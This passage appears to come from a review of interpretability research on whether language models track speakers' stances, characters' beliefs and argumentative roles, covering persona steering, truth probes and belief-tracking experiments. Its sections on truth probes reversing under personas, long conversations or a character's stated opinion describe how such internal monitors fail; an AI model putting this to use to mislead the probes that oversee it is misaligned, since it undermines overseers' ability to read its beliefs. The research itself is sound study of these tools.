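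The changes also affected the model's judgements. Steering along one axis shifted its ratings of words on the others. Under the conservative persona, these shifts correlated more strongly with that persona's own pattern of alignments (.74) than with the liberal persona's (.57). Under the liberal persona, they also correlated more strongly with its own pattern (.59) than with the conservative persona's (.44).

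Kozlowski and colleagues then compared these patterns with real partisan writing. Word2vec, a method from 2013, represents each word by a list of numbers learned from the words that appear near it. They trained one set of word2vec models on liberal news, podcasts and campaign emails, and another on conservative ones, with 69 million tokens on each side. For each pair of axes, they calculated how much the alignment differed between the liberal and conservative word2vec models, and how much it differed between the two personas. Across eight language models, the average correlation between the two sets of differences was .64.

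A sceptic can fairly cite this result, because word2vec learns only which words occur close together and does not track speakers or follow arguments. If that is enough to reproduce much of the difference between liberal and conservative patterns of judgement, a language model could have learned those patterns from co-occurrence too. Rich, position-like structure in a network is therefore not evidence that it has followed any reasoning.

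But the researchers had to train word2vec on liberal and conservative texts separately, because a single model has only one list of numbers per word and would have blended the two sides. The language models learned from mixed text and could produce either pattern after a single sentence of instruction. Something in their activations must select the pattern, and shallow statistics, as defined earlier, don't include that selection. So co-occurrence may explain what a network learns about each side, but the network still has to distinguish the sides.

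The prompt specified which side the model should take, so the experiment doesn't show that the model would select the right pattern after reading an unlabelled speech. Also, the liberal–conservative axis changed by far the most and is in 32 of the 528 pairs behind the correlation of .64, so part of the match could come simply from each side's approval of itself.

Personas also cause a problem for truth probes. Kozlowski and colleagues trained probes on uncontroversial statements, with no persona, and the probes were 94% to 99% accurate on new statements of the same kind. The researchers then applied them to controversial claims that liberals usually endorse. The standard linear probe gave these claims a median probability of being true of 86% with no persona, 98% under the liberal persona, and well below 50% under the conservative persona. The probe was the same each time, so the difference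 must have come from the model's activations.

Sturgeon and colleagues found that role-play prompts had a much smaller effect. This may be because their historical characters' claims are plainly false today, while Americans still dispute the claims discussed here. The truth probes mostly remained accurate on ordinary facts under both personas.

Researchers have seen the directions for factual truth in a model's activations reverse during a conversation, and a probe for stance could fail in the same way. A probe that works when one person is speaking therefore needs testing again after the viewpoint changes, which happens with every turn in a debate.

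## Keeping two sides apart and tracking claim, objection and reply

A network that has inferred that someone at the meeting supports the road charge still has to connect that stance with the shopkeeper rather than Ms Okafor, a step researchers call binding. In the earlier example with two disagreeing speakers, a predictor that pooled their words could not identify which of them was the supporter. The network also has to identify what each passage does in the argument, because a speaker who concedes a point usually goes on to answer it, while one who presses it does not. There is strong evidence that networks bind facts to characters in simple stories, but much less evidence about binding in arguments, and even less about argumentative roles.

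### A truth direction that changes with the side

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, studied the activations of Gemma 3 27B, an instruction-tuned Google model, during a two-sided argument. They gave the model a set of yes/no questions, each once with "Yes" as its answer and once with "No", and recorded the activations as it processed that word. They trained a linear probe on generic questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, to separate factual answers from non-factual ones. They call the resulting direction "factuality".

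Their first probe scored false answers as more factual than true ones when the researchers told the model that it was "opposite day" and added two examples of reversed answers. The probe may have been detecting which answer the model was expected to give, which is normally the true one. They therefore added opposite-day prompts to the probe's training data, so that it had to separate true from false answers whether or not the model was expected to reverse them.

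They summarised the probe's scores as a margin:

margin = sum over all questions of (score of the factual answer − score of the other answer)

Suppose the probe gives a factual "No" a score of 2 and a false "Yes" a score of −1 (the figures are invented). That question adds 3 to the margin. If the scores were swapped, it would subtract 3. A negative margin therefore means that, overall, the probe scores false answers higher than factual ones.

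The researchers then gave Gemma a published conversation in which a model discusses its own consciousness, followed by questions such as "Do you experience qualia?" (qualia are subjective experiences). They treated denying qualia as the factual answer. The margin for these questions went from positive before the conversation to negative by its end. The share of Gemma's own answers that matched the researchers' labels also fell, from 86.4% to 36.4%. On general facts, the margin stayed roughly the same and accuracy fell only from 99% to 95%, so the reversal was not due to a general failure of the probe.

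For the two-sided version, the researchers used a script in which two language models argue about whether they are conscious. One claims they are, and the other denies it. After a few turns, the margin began to switch back and forth depending on which side Gemma was playing.

Stories changed the margin much less than the conversations did. After Gemma had apparently written a science fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun, the margin for questions about the story hardly changed. A story about a language model gaining consciousness changed it somewhat more. The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma showed similar but weaker changes, and the 4-billion-parameter version showed little change, though the researchers note that the smallest model may just be worse at processing long contexts.

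Lampinen and colleagues interpret these changes as role play, meaning that the activations reorganise to suit the model's part without any deeper change in what it knows or "believes". One piece of evidence comes from another conversation, in which the model makes claims about chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. The margin for questions about chakras became negative, then moved part of the way back when the researchers added an exchange in which the model criticises its earlier answers.

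The results were also much the same whether Gemma had written its side of a conversation or the researchers had pasted in text from elsewhere. This helps the argument about prediction, because a base model in training also processes text it did not write.

The researchers did not verify that the direction affects the model's answers. They measured the activations after supplying an answer, too late for the activations to influence it. They did steer the model just before it answered, but along a different direction, one trained to predict "Yes" or "No". With no prior conversation, this steering made "Yes" more likely. After the chakra conversation it made "Yes" less likely, but after the consciousness conversation its effect did not reverse.

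The two-sided experiment is also weaker evidence than it appears that the network binds positions to speakers. It shows that the activations follow the current side, but not that the network retains the other side's position. A network whose activations reflected only the position in the latest message would produce the same pattern, since that message has just asserted or denied consciousness. The test would be harder if each message ended with small talk about the weather, or if the researchers measured the activations after a speaker's name but before the speaker's message. If the network binds positions to speakers, the name alone should be enough for the activations to reflect that speaker's side.

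The results for stories suggest that this direction would be a poor guide to which side a for-and-against essay is presenting. The essay's author, like a storyteller, presents views without adopting them. If activity along the direction stays constant in stories because the model is writing as an author, it should also stay constant when an essay moves from "Arguments for" to "Arguments against". The network would then need some other state to track the position being presented.

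### A character's opinion in place of the truth

A probe meant to detect truth can also follow the opinion of someone the model is only reading about. This can happen with contrast-consistent search, a method from *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) that looks for what a model knows without using any correct answers. The researcher makes two copies of a film review, one ending with the statement that it is positive and the other with the statement that it is negative. The method then searches the model's activations for a probe. The probabilities the probe gives the two statements should add up to 1, as they would for any statement and its opposite, and should not both be close to one half.

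Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes/no property of the reviews, not only truth, can satisfy these conditions perfectly. For example, if half the reviews mention a dog, a probe can give "It is positive" a probability of 1 for those reviews and 0 for the others, and do the reverse for "It is negative". So the method may find whatever property is most prominent in the activations.

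To test the method in practice, the researchers gave reviews to Chinchilla, a base model with 70 billion parameters. Before each review, the prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies. Either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", chosen at random, followed the review. The probes usually identified whether the review was favourable when the prompt didn't mention Alice, but when it did, they accurately identified her opinion and failed to identify the review's. A plot of the activations showed two large groups according to Alice's opinion, each containing smaller groups according to the actual review, so the network had kept the two opinions separate even though the probes detected only Alice's.

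However, Farquhar and colleagues say in a footnote that they don't know whether the probes were tracking Alice's opinion. Each text contained one "positive" or "negative" from Alice and another at the end, and the probes may only have detected whether the two words were the same. In another version, they ended each text with "Banana" or "Shed", and many of the probes learned to detect which of those words was there instead, which isn't evidence that the network was tracking anyone's views.

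Another of their experiments is harder to explain by matching words. The model had to choose the topic of a final text from two options, such as company or animal, after seeing Alice answer some examples. Alice dislikes capitalism, so she always gives the wrong answer when the topic is a company. She says nothing about the final text. Yet almost half of the probes from contrast-consistent search gave Alice's wrong answer when that text was about a company, while doing relatively well on other topics. The probes differed only in their random starting values, and the other unsupervised methods mostly still gave the true answer.

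Here the network had to work out Alice's answer from a general description of her and a few examples. This resembles working out what an opponent of the road charge would say about a new proposal. But the network may have been continuing a pattern of wrong answers about companies without attributing the pattern to Alice. A test could tell these explanations apart by introducing a second character who answers correctly and changing only the name before the final answer.

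Lampinen and colleagues also tried contrast-consistent search on Gemma. They ran it 100 times and kept the 70 probes that classified generic facts well with no conversation beforehand. After the long conversations, many of these probes did worse than chance even on generic facts. Whatever the method shows about Alice, it is therefore a poor way to find out what a model treats as true during a debate.

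Farquhar and colleagues expect the general problem to persist because internal states that represent other people's beliefs, such as those of political groups or famous people, would help a model predict internet text. This is premise 2 again, and they offer it as a reason to expect such states rather than as a finding.

### Who believes what in a story

Psychologists have long tested whether children can keep track of someone else's mistaken belief, and researchers have adapted these tests for language models. In one story from *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024), a barista called Noor fills a jug with oat milk, and a coworker then replaces the oat milk with almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version of the story but not in the other. The researchers followed each version with a statement about what was in the jug and recorded the activations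 of Mistral-7B-Instruct. They then trained two linear probes on each attention head, one to predict whether the statement was true and the other to predict whether Noor would believe it.

Many attention heads encoded what was true. Most heads predicted Noor's belief no better than chance, but some in the middle layers did so with more than 80% accuracy.

That figure is more informative than it looks, because neither underlying fact alone determines whether Noor believes a statement. She believes the true statement if she saw the swap and the false one if she didn't. A linear probe takes a weighted sum and compares it with a threshold. Given one number for whether the statement is true and another for whether Noor saw the swap, it can classify at most three of the four combinations correctly, or 75%. If the probe does better than that on a head, the head probably contains the combination itself,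 which means the network has already computed Noor's belief. However, the margin above 75% is small, and this inference depends on the head storing the two facts as separate numbers.

Zhu and colleagues then tested whether the model uses this information, by steering it as it answered questions about what such characters believe:

| Steering | Correct when the character is right | Correct when the character is mistaken | Both correct |
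|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Random direction | 97% | 33% | 32% |
| Towards "the character believes it" | 96% | 30% | 29% |
| Towards "the character believes it, but it is false" | 85% | 66% | 58% |

Steering along the direction for the character's belief alone did not help. Steering along the direction for a disagreement between the character and reality doubled the accuracy on mistaken beliefs but lowered it on correct ones. The last column shows that the model got both answers right for some pairs, which would be impossible if steering just made it choose the outdated answer every time. The steering was the same for both versions of each story, so the model must already have distinguished them to some extent, even though without steering it usually gave the wrong answer for the mistaken character.

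These stories contain one character's view and the facts, whereas a debate contains at least two people's views, none of which has to match the facts. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, studied stories with two characters, mainly using Llama 3 70B Instruct. In a typical story, Bob fills one container with beer and Carla fills another with coffee. The model has to answer a question about what one character believes a container holds.

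They propose that the model answers in the following steps:

1. It marks each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind in the story.
2. At the word for each drink, it stores the marks for the character and container that go with it.
3. When the question mentions Carla and her container, it uses their marks to find the mark for the matching drink, which here is "second drink".
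4. It uses that mark to find the word "coffee".

They call each retrieval a lookback. To test the account, they took the activations at the last token before the answer in one story and copied them into another, the original story. The original story's answer was "coffee", its second drink. The story they copied from used different drinks, and its answer was "tea", its first drink. When they copied activations after layer 56, the original story's answer became "tea", as one would expect if the word itself had been copied. When they copied them at layers 34 to 52, the answer became "beer", which was the first drink in the original story but the right answer in neither. So at those layers, the activations held something like "first drink" and not yet the name of any drink.

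This is some of the clearest evidence that a network binds information to characters. A network that handled the meeting this way might store the shopkeeper's stance beside the words that revealed it and retrieve it only when the shopkeeper spoke again. Prakash and colleagues suggest that training favours this method because the details a network will need depend on text it has not yet processed.

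They found another lookback in stories that specify whether one character can see what the other does. If Bob can observe Carla, the model retrieves information about Carla and uses it to update its representation of Bob's beliefs. A similar mechanism would help predict a reply, since a debater can only answer an objection he has heard.

But each character in these stories acts only once, while a debater speaks many times, and a model has to piece together the debater's position from several turns. Marks for "first" and "second" may not be enough for that. The tests also covered 80 stories whose questions the model had already answered correctly. And when the characters cannot see each other, asking what Carla believes is much like asking what she poured.

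A larger gap is that these beliefs are about facts. A reader who knows whether Noor saw the swap can infer what she believes about the milk. Opinions can't be inferred from what people have seen, because two residents who have read the same traffic figures can disagree about the road charge. *Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind* (2023) describes a method that keeps a separate diagram for each character outside the model, including what each character thinks another believes. This method also covers only beliefs about the current state of the world and explicitly leaves out opinions.

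Some evidence about real arguments comes from models' answers. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with the study of lawmakers' names, tested whether Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro could separate the speakers in 1,196 conversations from Intelligence Squared, a series of public debates. The researchers removed the speakers' names and ran each conversation together as one block of text. Gemini attributed 82% of the words to the right speaker when there were two speakers, 76% when there were three and 69% when there were four.

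Assigning everything to the more talkative of two speakers would score at least 50%, so Gemini was clearly doing more than that. But it could have relied on changes of style, phrases such as "I disagree with my opponent", or memory of the transcripts, which are public, so these scores don't show that it separated the speakers by their positions.

### The same sentence as a reason or a concession

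"Some customers who drive will stay away" is a reason against the road charge if Ms Okafor says it, and a concession if the shopkeeper does. Leaving aside quotation and irony, its role depends on two things, namely the speaker's stance and the side that the sentence favours:

| Speaker | Sentence favours the charge | Sentence counts against the charge |
|---|---|---|
| Supports the charge | Reason | Concession |
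| Opposes the charge | Concession | Reason |

This table has the same structure as Noor's beliefs. A network that tracks the speaker's stance and the direction of each sentence has enough information to tell reasons from concessions without a separate record of roles. A linear probe for the role could still fail, because it would classify at most three of the four cells correctly. If such a probe succeeded on sentences like these, with no other clue to the role, that would be good evidence that the network had combined the stance with the sentence's direction.

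Most real sentences do contain other clues. Writers introduce concessions with "I grant that", replies with "however" and other people's objections with "critics argue". A probe could score well by detecting such phrases, as the classifiers in the argument-mining studies did. To rule this out, researchers should compare the probe with a classifier given only those phrases, or test it on passages that lack them.

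The broadest study of related abilities examines discourse relations, the ways one piece of text relates to another, such as by giving its cause or contrasting with it. In *Probing LLMs for Multilingual Discourse Generalization Through a Unified Label Set*, Eichin, Liu and colleagues (2025) sorted more than 224,000 examples in 13 languages into 17 relations. One of these, called adversative, includes both concession and contrast. They trained probes on 23 language models, many of them base models.

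Their probes used attention scores, which measure how strongly a model draws on one token when processing another. For each attention head, the researchers took the highest score within the earlier passage, within the later passage and between the two. Probes on the larger models identified the relation with up to about 58% accuracy. For comparison, the researchers trained a specialised system on all the languages together, and it reached 47.9%. The middle layers carried the most information useful across languages.

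Attention scores don't include the identity of the word, so these probes could not detect markers such as "however" directly. They could detect them indirectly if some head attends strongly to such words. Comparison with the specialised system doesn't show how much this matters, because that system is also a language model that reads the whole text. A classifier given only these markers would show how well the task can be done from them alone. Probe scores also can't show whether the models use the information the probes detect.

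Miao and Kan (2025), in *Discursive Circuits*, tested which internal connections GPT-2 medium uses when choosing a continuation that fits "so" or "but". They gave the model an opening such as "Bob is hungry" and two possible continuations, "he goes to the canteen" and "the canteen is closed". The model should choose the first after "so" and the second after "but". They then ran the "but" version while replacing the signals on selected connections with those from the "so" version. If this restored the preference for "he goes to the canteen", those connections helped carry the effect of the word.

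For most relations, about 0.2% of the network's connections restored around 90% of the original preference. A set of connections that other researchers had identified for a different task, working out who received an object, restored only about 50%, and a random set of similar size restored almost nothing. The connections found with one scheme for labelling discourse relations also worked well on examples from two other schemes.

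So a language model can have a compact mechanism that changes its predictions after "but". Predicting what follows the "But" in the shopkeeper's speech requires something similar. However, only the connective changed between the two versions, so the experiment can't show what the network does when a writer doesn't mark the relation with a connective. The researchers had also trained the model further on this task, after which it was correct about 80% of the time.

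This research also uses "concession" differently from how it is used in debate. "Bob is hungry, but the canteen is closed" counts as a concession because the second half denies what the first leads us to expect, even though nobody is arguing or admitting a point to an opponent. Miao and Kan also built one set of connections for comparisons, covering both concession and contrast. With about 300 connections, such general sets worked as well as the sets for individual relations. The distinction between concession and contrast matters in a debate, because a speaker who draws a contrast has not admitted anything.

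There is therefore less evidence about roles than about stance. For stance, researchers have trained probes on some lawmakers, tested them on others and used the same directions to change the slant of essays. The closest experiments for roles are those on discourse relations, but they examine how two passages fit together rather than who is answering whom. An objection's target is often in someone else's speech and may be several turns back. Neither the stance experiments nor the discourse experiments tested whether a network links an objection to its target, or a reply to the objection it answers.

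*A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2026) uses more suitable categories. It tests whether models can tell claims from premises and identify whether one statement supports another, attacks it or is unrelated to it. GPT models did better than Llama and DeepSeek models. But the researchers asked the models for labels and compared these with human ones, so the results show what models can do on request, as do GPT-4o's guesses about people's party affiliation.

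A paper's title can also make evidence about roles seem more plentiful than it is. *Latent Debate* (2025) describes a model's internal processing as a set of arguments for and against a claim. It treats each token's activations at each layer except the last as one argument, so a model with 32 layers that reads a 20-token sentence contains 20 × 31 = 620 arguments, whatever the sentence says. The framework may help explain how a model reaches a yes-or-no decision, but these activations are arguments only by definition, which doesn't show that the network distinguishes claims from objections.

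### Conflict within a model's reasoning

Some recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and it can read like an argument, with "Wait, that can't be right" followed by another attempt. Kim and colleagues call this a society of thought. They compared the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 on 8,262 problems with that of DeepSeek-V3, an instruction-tuned model built from the same base model, and used Gemini to identify four kinds of conversational behaviour in each text. After adjusting for length, R1's reasoning was 21 percentage points more likely to contain a shift of perspective and 19 points more likely to contain a reconciliation of conflicting views. The reasoning of QwQ-32B, another reasoning model, was also 29 points more likely to contain a conflict of perspectives than that of its instruction-tuned counterpart.

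The researchers looked for an internal cause of this behaviour in a smaller Llama model trained to imitate R1's output. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the model's activations into 32,768 features and chose feature 30939, which responds to expressions of surprise or realisation such as "Oh!". It is active on 0.016% of tokens, and 65.7% of the passages that activate it are conversational.

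They then steered the model along this feature while it solved 1,024 arithmetic puzzles. In one puzzle, the numbers 25, 30, 3 and 4 have to make 32, and a solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The lower two rows of the table give the change in the number of occurrences per solution, adjusted for length:

| Measure | Feature suppressed | No steering | Feature amplified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles solved | 23.8% | 27.1% | 54.8% |
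| Conflicts of perspective | −1.35 | – | +1.06 |
| Reconciliations | −0.05 | – | +0.42 |

Amplifying the feature doubled the share of puzzles the model solved and produced more conflicts and reconciliations. Steering along other features common in conversation helped too, but much less. On average, these features raised accuracy about 4 points more than features unrelated to conversation did.

But the feature responds to surprise, not to who holds which position. The "perspectives" in these solutions are mostly different attempts at the same problem. Gemini counted phrases such as "No, actually" as conflict, so a model that corrects its own arithmetic meets that definition of conflict without representing two sides. Steering towards "Oh!" may also produce more such phrases, which could explain part of the rise in conflicts, though probably not the rise in correct answers.

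Even if the conflicts were real disagreements, they would be indirect evidence about what learning to predict text does to a network. R1 became a reasoning model through reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training strengthens whatever led to good ones. A habit of arguing with itself could develop because it helps solve problems, even if it had never helped predict text. The Llama model did learn by predicting text, but R1 had written that text after its reinforcement learning.

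Kim and colleagues came closer to the question by training a base model, Qwen-2.5-3B, on the same kind of puzzle with reinforcement learning, rewarding only correct answers and the right format. Over 250 steps, the share of puzzles it solved rose from almost none to about 58%, and questions followed by answers and conflicts of perspective became more common in its output. Reinforcement learning mostly strengthens behaviour that a model already produces occasionally, so the model had probably learned to write such exchanges through next-token prediction, perhaps from the many conversations in its training text. But this is evidence about what the base model could write, not about what it represented when reading other people's arguments.

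Reconciliation hardly increased during this training. The researchers suggest that the different approaches competed instead of combining. That works well enough in a puzzle, because one correct attempt makes the failed ones irrelevant, but a debater who responded to each objection by proposing something else would never answer any of them.
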